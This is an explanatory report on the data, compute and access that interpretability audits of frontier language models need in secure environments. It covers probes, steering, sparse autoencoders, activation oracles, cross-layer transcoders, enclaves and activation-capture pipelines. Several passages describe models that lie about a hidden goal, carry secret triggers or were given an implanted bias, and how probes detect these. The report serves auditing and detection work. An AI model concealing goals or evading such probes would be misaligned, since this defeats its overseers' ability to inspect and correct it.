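# Compute and data demands of interpretability work in secure environments

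## Activations, secure environments and why the two conflict

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, researchers run text through a model, record the numbers it computes along the way and look for patterns in them. The amount they have to record varies widely by method.

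Anyone with enough hardware can do this on a model whose developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. Most developers of the strongest models keep their weights private because weights are expensive to produce and a thief could misuse them. Outside auditors, such as government institutes or non-profits that check a developer's safety claims, can therefore usually reach the internals only in a secure environment, a setting where they can compute on the model but cannot freely copy data out.

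### What an activation is

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It first split the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. It then replaced each token with a list of numbers from a learned table, a step called embedding.

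Take the token "Dallas". Its list of numbers goes through a stack of layers of two alternating kinds. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the list at "Dallas" can come to carry something about "the state containing". An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) works on that one position alone. Neither kind replaces the list. Each computes a contribution from it and adds the contribution back in:

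x(after the layer) = x(before the layer) + what the layer computed

After the final layer, the model converts the list at the last position of the prompt into a score for every possible next token, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, which makes it a convenient place to take measurements. From here on, "activation" means the vector of numbers at one layer for one token. Researchers most often take activations from the residual stream. Copying activations out of a running model for analysis is called capture, or sometimes harvesting.

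The vector's width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. The model card for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. At two bytes per number, one layer's activation for a single token takes up about 14 kilobytes, compared with a few bytes for the token as text.

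Recording activations can reveal intermediate steps that do not appear in a model's text. In the Dallas example, the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet Lindsey and colleagues found a group of internal patterns that stood for Texas. When they suppressed these and switched on the patterns for California, which they had located with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore influenced the answer, though a memorised shortcut seems to have operated alongside it. This example is clearer than most, because the researchers report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from the successes.

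### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations to untangle this. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

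x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The directions d and the offset b stay fixed after training, and n is usually many times the width of x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where its coefficient is large. Anthropic found a feature in a Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what the MLP layers compute instead of reconstructing a single activation.

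An SAE can be trained without specifying which concepts to look for. This makes it attractive to an auditor who does not know what might be wrong with a model, but it also means that training takes a lot of data. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, estimates that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions of tokens.

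A probe is much smaller, and it answers one question that the researcher has fixed in advance. The common version, the linear probe, is a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

To train a probe, the researcher needs activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest replies. The finished probe for a model of width 7,168 consists of 7,169 numbers.

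*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows what a probe can add to reading the transcript. It compares two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, one of which is lying because it does have the goal. Once the written reasoning is removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader cannot tell from the words alone which denials are lies. A probe on the activations separated the two sets with an AUC of 99.5%, which means that a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time. The probe was a small transformer that read six layers and many tokens together, rather than a linear probe.

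Plain linear probes have performed less consistently. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work in which they scored 0.96 to 0.999 on deception scenarios held out from training. It also cites a mean of 0.376, which is worse than chance, for probes tested outside their training domain on four models. Those models had undergone further reinforcement learning that never optimised against the probe. An auditor probably cannot assume that a probe will still work on a new model version, and would have to capture fresh activations at least to check it.

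Steering writes to the model instead of reading from it. The researcher adds a vector v, scaled by some strength α, to the activations while the model runs, and watches how the behaviour changes:

x → x + αv

The vector can be an SAE feature. Anthropic set the bridge feature artificially high in a version of Claude that the public could try, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*. Goodfire turned features of Kimi K2 Thinking up and down while the model was still writing out its reasoning, which ordinary prompting generally doesn't interfere with. For audits, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests adding a vector for a trait such as cautiousness and measuring how much the outputs change.

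### Levels of access

The demand that outsiders be able to use such methods goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an audit limited to inputs and outputs provides far less scrutiny than one that can examine the model's internals. The paper also describes technical, physical and legal arrangements that could give auditors this access while keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

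The field has since more or less settled on three tiers of access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as follows. Black-box access lets the evaluator query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the written chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, or a limited view of activations. White-box access includes all the activations and gradients (the training signals that show how a small change would alter the output) and the ability to change internal states. Here it also covers the weights and the architecture.

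The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is not sharp. A linear probe on one layer could be possible under a generous grey-box arrangement, while steering requires changing internal states, which Charnock and colleagues place in the white-box tier. Definitions also vary. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with grey-box access has logs, prompts and records of tool calls but no model internals, so a "grey-box audit" may not involve activations.

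Tlaie and Farrell list a further level, de facto white-box access, which lets an evaluator run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. This level matters more than the others for secure environments. In principle, it would be enough for an SAE, a probe or a steering experiment, provided that the environment does not restrict which processes the evaluator can run and the machine has enough capacity for them.

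### Kinds of secure environment

The simplest arrangement keeps the model's parameters on the developer's own cluster, and the auditor connects through an interface that accepts certain requests or programs. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that disable themselves and logs of every operation as typical safeguards. The drawback is that the developer, who is being audited, runs the computers and can restrict or watch what the auditor does on them.

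Alternatively, the auditor can travel to a room at the developer's premises. Other industries do this routinely, with escorts, personnel screening and bans on wireless connections for outside devices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that developers could share certain material on-site with only part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

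A government evaluator may have its own system with no connection to outside networks. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a short post by an evaluation group that contributed to the paper of the same name, mentions access to weights in a SCIF, the American term for a secure room for classified material. If the government owns the machines, the developer has to hand over a copy of the model and trust the facility with it. The auditor has to bring in all the software and data the analysis needs.

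The newest option is an enclave in a commercial cloud. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU used to run large models. The enclave kept Google's weights private from the evaluators and their test questions private from Google, and only aggregate scores came out before it shut down. The trial ran benchmarks, which need prompts and answers but not activations.

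An enclave is an area of a processor that neither the rest of the machine nor its owner can read. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with it, so a cloud operator who inspected the memory chips would find only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave stops. To prove what software is running, the chip uses a different key, derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the collected fingerprints to produce a report called an attestation, and anyone can use the manufacturer's public certificates to check that the report came from a genuine chip. An outside party releases their data only if the fingerprints match those of the software they agreed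 to. Running a workload in enclaves, on processors and GPUs built for it, is called confidential computing.

Using an enclave still requires some trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantee fails if the chip's secrets leak or if the manufacturer and the cloud provider collude, and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware to check them. Attestation also shows only which program is running. If the agreed program can send data out, it can leak data even inside the enclave, so its outgoing connections have to be removed or tightly limited.

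### The conflict

These arrangements all exist to stop data from moving, but the methods that examine a model in the most depth tend to move the most data. A benchmark produces a table of scores, while an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking began with a capture of activations from 3 billion tokens at a single layer, which Goodfire puts at about 33 terabytes after compression. The model's own weights, at the four bits each that Moonshot AI uses for most of them, work out to somewhat over half a terabyte. A limit on outgoing data (egress) tight enough to prevent theft of the weights would therefore also block the SAE's training data, which is many times larger.

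For a developer, a large export of activations is sensitive as well as bulky. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, possibly to the point of recovering some of its parameters.

Deeper access to a model does not always mean exporting more data. A steering experiment needs access as deep as any method described here, but its result may be a few paragraphs of text. A linear probe also reads internal states, and it fits in a file smaller than most photographs. Even for an SAE, nearly all the traffic runs between the GPUs that hold the model and the machines that train the autoencoder, and the mathematics doesn't require those machines to be outside the secure boundary. If they are inside, handling the 33 terabytes takes disks and a fast internal network, but no permission to export the data. The auditor then needs whoever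 runs the environment to provide storage, GPU time and the right to run unfamiliar code next to the weights.

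## How much data and compute each method needs

Four numbers determine how much storage a capture needs:

bytes = tokens × vector width × places recorded × bytes per number

A place is a point in the model where the researcher records one vector for every token, such as the residual stream after the thirtieth layer. Each vector in Kimi K2 Thinking has 7,168 numbers, so at two bytes per number, one place needs about 14 kilobytes per token. The residual stream after all 61 layers needs about 0.87 megabytes per token. At that rate, a page of 500 English words, which is about 3 kilobytes as plain text, produces almost 600 megabytes of activations.

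Storing activations for three billion tokens takes 43 terabytes at one layer and 2.6 petabytes at all 61 layers, before compression. Compression saved Goodfire roughly a quarter, bringing its one-layer capture to about 33 terabytes on disk. Saving much more usually means giving up precision. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training a relative of the SAE, rounds each number to one byte before compressing it. The paper reports that this shrank the data by a factor of up to 3.6, but also that the stored activations for one training run went from about 20 terabytes to about 4, which would be a factor of five. Whichever figure is right, the rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

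The amount of data depends much more on how many tokens the researcher runs and how many places they record than on the size of the model. Kimi K2 Thinking has over a hundred times as many parameters as Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose vectors are 3,584 numbers wide, but its vectors are only twice as wide, so it produces only twice as much data per token at one layer.

### Compute for capture and training

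The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For a forward pass, which takes tokens through the model from input to output, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Kimi K2 Thinking uses only some of its parameters for each token. All but one of its layers contain 384 alternative sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. According to Moonshot AI, about 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters are active for any one token, so three billion tokens take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers, so it underestimates the compute needed for long documents.

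Training costs about three times as much per parameter, because after each forward pass the computer works backwards through the network to find out how every weight should change:

operations ≈ 6 × SAE parameters × tokens

An SAE with eight features for every number in the activation has 57,344 features. It needs one weight from each of the activation's 7,168 numbers to each feature, and as many again to reconstruct the activation, which makes about 822 million parameters. Training it on three billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and capturing the activations takes thirteen times as many. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the capture takes 107 GPU-hours and the training takes 8.

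Training the SAEs can easily take more compute than capturing the activations. Both formulas multiply by the number of tokens, so the ratio depends only on the parameter counts. The two amounts of compute are equal when the SAEs have a third as many parameters as the model has active ones, which is 10.7 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking. One SAE with about 740,000 features reaches that size, and one with a million features takes 1.4 times as much compute to train as the activations take to capture.

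Adding layers has the same effect. A forward pass goes through every layer anyway, so recording all 61 takes more storage but hardly any more compute. Each layer needs its own SAE, though, and training 61 of the smaller SAEs takes nearly five times as much compute as the capture. Researchers also rarely know in advance how strongly to penalise the use of many features, so they run a sparsity sweep, training several copies of each SAE with different penalties and comparing them. With five penalties per layer, training takes over twenty times as much compute as the capture.

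These ratios assume that the researcher captures the activations once and keeps them. The alternative is to feed activations from the running model straight into the SAE and delete them after use. Google DeepMind researchers trained a large set of SAEs on the Gemma 2 models and found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them again (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). They expect this to hold in general, with some exceptions, such as when disk space has a hard limit, the disks are too slow, or the researcher already knows the exact training settings.

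An auditor in a secure environment could easily run into the first two. Streaming would then need far less space than storing the full capture. Training works better on shuffled activations, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, and Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs in batches of about a million. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a million activations at one layer take up 14 gigabytes, compared with 43 terabytes for the full capture. However, each failed training run would require another 107 GPU-hours of capture. Training several SAEs side by side on the same stream avoids some of this repeated capture if there is enough GPU memory.

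### Google DeepMind's SAE suites

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The two models have 26 and 42 layers, which makes 204 places. They also trained SAEs on a few layers of the 27B version. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or over 2,000 SAEs counting copies with different sparsity settings.

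The smallest SAEs, with about 16,000 features, trained on 4 billion tokens each, those with a million features on 16 billion, and nearly all the others on 8 billion. The team stored every number in four bytes rather than two. For 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9B model, the volume formula gives 115 terabytes, close to the roughly 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) that the team reports. In total, the team stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes).

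Gemma Scope also used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the training formula, Gemma Scope used more than 6 × 10²² operations. Running each Gemma model once over the necessary tokens would take one to two per cent of that, and almost all the rest presumably went into training SAEs. For the single SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, capturing the activations takes most of the compute.

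Reading the stored activations back was also a bottleneck, because an SAE is a shallow network and processes them quickly. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or about 8 billion a day. To keep up, a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues got around this with servers that read the data once and passed it to several training runs. A secure facility with enough disk space may therefore still be too slow for an auditor if the disks are accessed over an ordinary network connection.

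The successor covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times the earlier figure, and over a trillion trained parameters. The technical paper, also called *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists SAEs at the same three places in every layer, in two widths and two sparsity settings. Four layers in each model have SAEs in more widths and sparsity settings, with up to a million features. Every layer also has transcoders for its MLP.

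McDougall and colleagues don't state how many tokens they used to train each SAE, only that the training largely followed the earlier suite, but the volume formula allows a rough guess. The five models have 188 layers in total. If the team recorded activations at four places per layer (the three for SAEs plus the input that the transcoders need) and again used four bytes per number, 110 petabytes would hold around 10 billion tokens per model. The estimate doubles if they used two bytes per number, and falls if they stored separate activations for the chat versions of the models. Training a trillion parameters on 8 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²² operations, the same order of magnitude as the first suite.

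More SAEs for open models have been released since, including some that Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia. An auditor would seldom need SAEs as comprehensive as the Gemma suites, which cover every layer so that outside researchers can study whatever they like, including how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. Someone checking one model for one kind of problem can start with a single layer.

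### Why an SAE needs billions of tokens

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on even one layer takes a lot of text, while a few hundred labeled examples may be enough to train a probe. Training a probe means finding a single direction, and the labels guide the search. The researcher can also choose the examples so that half of them contain the property, however rare it is in ordinary text.

A linear probe for Kimi K2 Thinking has over 7,000 weights, so with only 500 training examples, some setting of the weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore meaningless, and the researcher has to keep the weights small and test the probe on examples it has never seen. When a probe works with so little data, it does so because the model already represents the property clearly.

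An SAE has to find tens of thousands of directions at once, without labels, from whatever text the model is run on. Each token mainly trains the few features active on it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with about 200 million activations each. These SAEs had 16,384 features, of which 32 could be active at a time, so the average feature was active for about 390,000 of those activations.

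That average doesn't show the rare features, which determine how much text is necessary. A concept that turns up once in ten million tokens provides 20 examples in a capture of 200 million tokens and 300 in a capture of three billion. Goodfire adds that larger models encode more concepts and draw finer distinctions between them, which takes richer data to pick up. Rare features matter especially to auditors, since a hidden objective or a secret trigger may hardly ever show up in normal text. More text won't help if it is the wrong kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a model whose makers had instilled a bias through synthetic documents. SAEs trained without those documents did not learn a clear feature for the concept behind the bias.

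It is less clear how many tokens an SAE needs. Goodfire considers tens of millions enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, but Lieberum and colleagues used at least 4 billion on a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Their largest SAEs had 64 times as many features as their smallest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. Neither team shows that its figure is the minimum, and Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality. An auditor with limited resources might do reasonably well with fewer tokens, though the SAE would probably miss the rarest features.

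### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle needs an amount of data and compute somewhere between that of a probe and an SAE. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English, such as "Is this statement true?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the question comes with a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds one recorded activation to the oracle's residual stream, scaled to match the activation already there.

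The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and has to learn to read these vectors. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and guessing the words before or after the recorded position. The last task can use any text because it needs no human labels. The training data contained about a million examples and 65 million tokens, with activations from three layers. Training took 10 H100-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. For a model with 70 billion, it took 90 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

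An activation oracle needs little data compared with an SAE. But because the oracle is a modified copy of the audited model, the auditor needs permission to train the developer's model as well as to read from it, whereas an SAE doesn't require permission to train the model. The original recipe may also give the oracle too few activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes feeding in activations from several layers and token positions at once, which increases the amount of activation data captured for each question.

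In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, which uses no questions, one copy of the model describes an activation and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, over six times what the oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took.

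### Cross-layer transcoders

The heaviest method is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse stand-in for the MLP layers of a whole model. At each layer, an encoder turns the vector that enters the MLP into a small set of active features, as in an SAE. A feature can then contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later ones:

MLP output at layer m ≈ b + D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + Dₘzₘ

Here z₁ is the vector of feature coefficients at layer 1, and D₁ contains the weights that map them to layer m. Researchers use this to trace how one feature leads to another as the model produces an answer.

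A CLT's parameter count grows with the square of the model's depth because every layer needs separate weights to each later layer. Kimi K2 Thinking has 61 layers, so its CLT would need 1,891 sets of output weights. With 57,344 features per layer, the CLT would have about 800 billion parameters, almost as many as the model itself. Training software usually keeps around 16 bytes per parameter in GPU memory, so holding this CLT during training would take about 160 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

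Researchers have mostly built CLTs for small models. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest versions of Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Draye and colleagues trained one on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and believe their software is the first open-source tool that can train a CLT for a model of that size. The run used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Its uncompressed activations took up 20 terabytes, which matches the volume formula for one vector per layer. However, training uses both the MLP's inputs and its outputs, and storing both would take twice as much space.

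Software that skips inactive features can reduce the arithmetic. McDougall and colleagues report that it makes the number of operations grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The reduction depends on how sparse the features are, and they are dense at the start of training. In Draye and colleagues' run, it took up to a third of the training for the number of active features per token to fall below 100, which is about where skipping begins to help for a CLT of that size. Skipping also leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the memory problem remains.

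### The methods compared

The table below shows the calculated requirements of each method for Kimi K2 Thinking, using the formulas above, with reported figures in a separate column. McDougall and colleagues say SAE suites need more resources than probes and steering but give no figures for probes or steering, so the first two rows use assumed sizes. The probe uses 500 texts of 200 tokens, with one activation from each text. For steering, the researcher averages the activations from 100 texts that show a trait, subtracts the average for 100 texts that don't, and then generates 1,000 replies of 500 tokens with the resulting vector added. All the SAEs and the CLT use three billion tokens and 57,344 features per place. The suite covers three places per layer at five sparsity settings. Storage figures assume no compression, and GPU time assumes an H100 at half its peak speed.

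| Method | Tokens through the model | Activations stored | Operations | H100 time | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100,000 | 7 MB | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 13 seconds | none |
| Steering | 540,000 | 3 MB | 3 × 10¹⁶ | about a minute | none |
| Activation oracle | 65 million | at most 2.8 TB | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours | Karvonen and colleagues: 10 H100-hours (8B model), 90 H200-hours (70B model) |
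| Single-layer SAE | 3 billion | 43 TB | 2 × 10²⁰ | 115 hours | Goodfire: 33 TB compressed, same model |
| Full SAE suite | 3 billion | 7.9 PB | 1.4 × 10²² | 7,600 hours | Lieberum and colleagues: about 20 PiB, over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; Google DeepMind: about 110 PB |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 3 billion | 5.2 PB | 1.5 × 10²² | 8,100 hours | Draye and colleagues: about 20 TB and 136 H100-hours (1B model) |

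The GPU times calculated above are best read as lower limits. For Karvonen and colleagues' two oracles, the training formula gives about a sixth of the time they report. For Draye and colleagues' CLT, it gives 2.5 hours instead of 17. Goodfire's capture took about 480 GPU-hours, compared with the calculated 107. Lieberum and colleagues reached half of peak speed on their TPUs, but their team had tuned the software for its own hardware. An auditor planning a single-layer SAE on a model of this size should probably budget 500 GPU-hours or more.

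The small numbers at the top of the table are also a little misleading. Kimi K2 Thinking has to be spread over eight GPUs to process any text, so even a probe that needs 13 seconds of computing occupies an eight-GPU machine while the researcher works.

After training, a probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token, and running the 57,344-feature SAE's encoder adds a little over 1% to the model's own compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder needs more because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. They consider it impractical to apply to every token of transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, which are common in audits. An auditor with many long transcripts could use a probe or an SAE to find suspicious passages, then generate written descriptions only for those.

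Some of the training can be reused from one version of a model to the next. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original model, then applied them to fine-tuned variants without further training. McDougall and colleagues initialized the SAEs for Gemma 3's chat versions from those for the base models, which made training faster. An auditor who returns for a fine-tuned update may therefore need far fewer tokens than the first time. Neither result covers a model trained from scratch, for which the auditor would most likely need a new full capture.

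## Capturing activations from a very large model

Capturing activations from a small model takes a few lines of code. Most researchers work in PyTorch, a software library that lets them attach a function called a hook to any part of a network. The hook runs whenever that part runs and can save its output.

Capturing activations from a model with a trillion parameters can be too slow to be practical. In an example from Goodfire, a setup that processes 100 tokens a second would need about a year for three billion tokens. Companies that serve models to customers use inference servers, programs that reorganise incoming requests to keep the GPUs busy. The leading open-source ones are vLLM and SGLang. Goodfire modified a copy of SGLang to save activations from Kimi K2 Thinking while the model ran.

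Goodfire also avoided decode, the slower of a language model's two modes. In decode, the model generates new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In prefill, it processes existing text and can handle thousands of tokens at once. Training an SAE requires activations but no new text, so prefill is enough. This works even for activations from the model's own replies, since the model can generate the replies first and then process them in a separate prefill run.

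### From the GPU to the disk

The forward pass, the transfer to main memory and the write to disk all run at different speeds. If the forward pass had to wait for the other two, the GPUs would stand idle for much of the time. Goodfire's pipeline separates them with buffers:

1. When the forward pass reaches the chosen layer, the GPU copies the activations to a staging buffer in its own memory. This is fast because the data stays on the GPU and the software has reserved the space in advance. The forward pass then carries on.
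2. The server adds a short record to a queue in main memory. The record contains the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a marker that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the CPU picks up the record, waits for the marker and moves the activations to main memory. They go into pinned memory, which stays at a fixed physical address so that the hardware can write to it directly.
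4. Another thread sorts the activations by document, compresses them and writes them to disk.

At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens a second, one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking produces 200 megabytes of activations a second on a machine with eight GPUs, far less than the roughly 60 gigabytes a second that the PCIe link between a single H100 and main memory can carry. All 61 layers would produce about 12 gigabytes a second, which the links could still handle, but ten such machines would together have to write over 120 gigabytes a second to disk.

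### Mixed batches, split prompts and several GPUs

An inference server usually processes several documents at once. It joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, and the attention layers use a mask to keep the requests apart. It also cuts long prompts into chunks and runs each chunk separately. A block of captured activations may therefore contain the end of one document, all of a second and the beginning of a third.

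An SAE processes one activation at a time, so it could train on such a block as it is, but labeling its features requires knowing which words produced each activation. Goodfire's writer thread uses the server's records to split each block into documents. For a chunked prompt, it adds the token's position within the chunk to the chunk's position within the document. The code also has to account for SGLang record fields that mean different things in prefill and decode. A mistake here would match activations with the wrong words, probably without causing a crash.

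Splitting the model across several GPUs causes another problem. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the layer's output, and the GPUs then add their parts together. With eight GPUs, capturing before this addition produces eight incomplete vectors, while capturing on every GPU afterwards produces eight copies of the same vector. Goodfire records the residual stream just after the MLP's output is added, when every GPU has the complete vector, so one copy is enough.

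### CUDA graphs

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the CPU normally launches each one separately. During decode, many kernels finish so quickly that launching them takes a noticeable share of the time. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs reduce this overhead. As *CoRun* (2026) explains, the server records a sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single launch. Replay works only if the operations, memory addresses and sizes match the recording, so servers record graphs for a range of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. For example, a batch of 31 tokens runs on a graph for 32, with one dummy token.

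An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it doesn't run when the server replays a CUDA graph. To use one, the researcher has to switch the server to eager mode, in which the CPU launches each kernel individually. This made little difference to Goodfire, which left out support for CUDA graphs to keep its code simple. Servers commonly run prefill in eager mode anyway, because prompts vary too much in length to record a graph for each length.

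It matters more to an auditor who wants to read or steer the model while it is writing. Newer tools avoid the problem by making the capture part of the recorded graph. IBM's plugin for vLLM does this by default, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, in which the graph copies activations to a reserved GPU buffer that the CPU empties in the background. This slowed offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8%, and a server under moderate load by 6% on average.

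These low figures apply only while the PCIe link can carry data as fast as the capture produces it. Beyond that point, the speed falls towards that of a system that stops for every copy. DMI-Lib can also skip some requests to keep the model running at full speed, but an auditor would probably rather wait than have gaps in the evidence.

Capture can also slightly change what the model computes. GPU software often merges neighbouring operations and keeps the values between them at higher precision. A capture point between those operations makes the software write the values out at the model's normal precision, which rounds them. When Yu and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model, most capture points, including those in the residual stream, left the output identical to the last bit. Capturing the queries and keys, two intermediate values in the attention layers, changed the output at the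 16-bit precision that models commonly use. They could not capture the attention scores because the merged operation never stores them.

### Goodfire's throughput

Goodfire reports processing 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, ten machines process three billion tokens in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire says a simpler approach would have taken "closer to a week" on the same hardware. A week would be nearly thirty times as long and use about 13,000 GPU-hours. The comparison is hard to check because the company doesn't describe the simpler approach.

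An auditor is unlikely to have ten such machines. On one machine, Goodfire's pipeline would take two and a half days and the simpler approach about ten weeks. If the auditor has access to the model for only a few weeks, training an SAE could be possible only with an efficient pipeline.

### vLLM-Lens

Few auditors have the resources to write their own version of an inference server. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a ready-made plugin for vLLM that Alan Cooney developed. The package page *vLLM-lens* explains that the user sends a normal request with extra settings, such as which layers to capture or which steering vector to add. The plugin finds where each request begins and ends in the mixed batch and applies the settings only to that part. One batch can therefore include plain questions alongside requests that use steering or activation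 oracles.

The plugin captures only one GPU's copy of the residual stream. Steering has to run on every GPU, because each one continues the computation with the changed values. Captured activations go to main memory, where the plugin compresses them without loss. The user receives them with the model's reply.

The developers compared the plugin, vLLM-Lens, with other tools on one GPU. They had OPT-30B, an older open-weight model from Meta, write 1,000 replies to prompts from the Alpaca dataset while each tool captured one layer of the residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models. It was 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight, another interpretability tool, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a library that many researchers use on small models. It was about 20% slower than vLLM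 running without capture.

The developers point out that they ran all the tests on Isambard, a British computing cluster for which they had also tuned their plugin, so the results may favour the plugin. A newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU in a provisional test but was still 1.9 times slower on four. The developers expect their plugin to have a bigger advantage in real audits, which mix several techniques, but they haven't measured this.

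In a second test, on much larger models, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples, using machines with four H100s each. Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 Thinking with about as many parameters, took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on four machines, or roughly 1.2 GPU-hours. Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two GPUs. Probing a trillion-parameter model can therefore be quick once the model is running. The developers give no times for other tools on the large models, so the test doesn't show how much faster vLLM-Lens is at that scale.

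vLLM-Lens only works with the residual stream. This is enough for most probes, steering, activation oracles and many SAEs, but transcoders also need the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers. According to the developers, coding agents can add further capture points fairly easily, though the operator of a secure environment might want to review the changed code before running it next to the weights.

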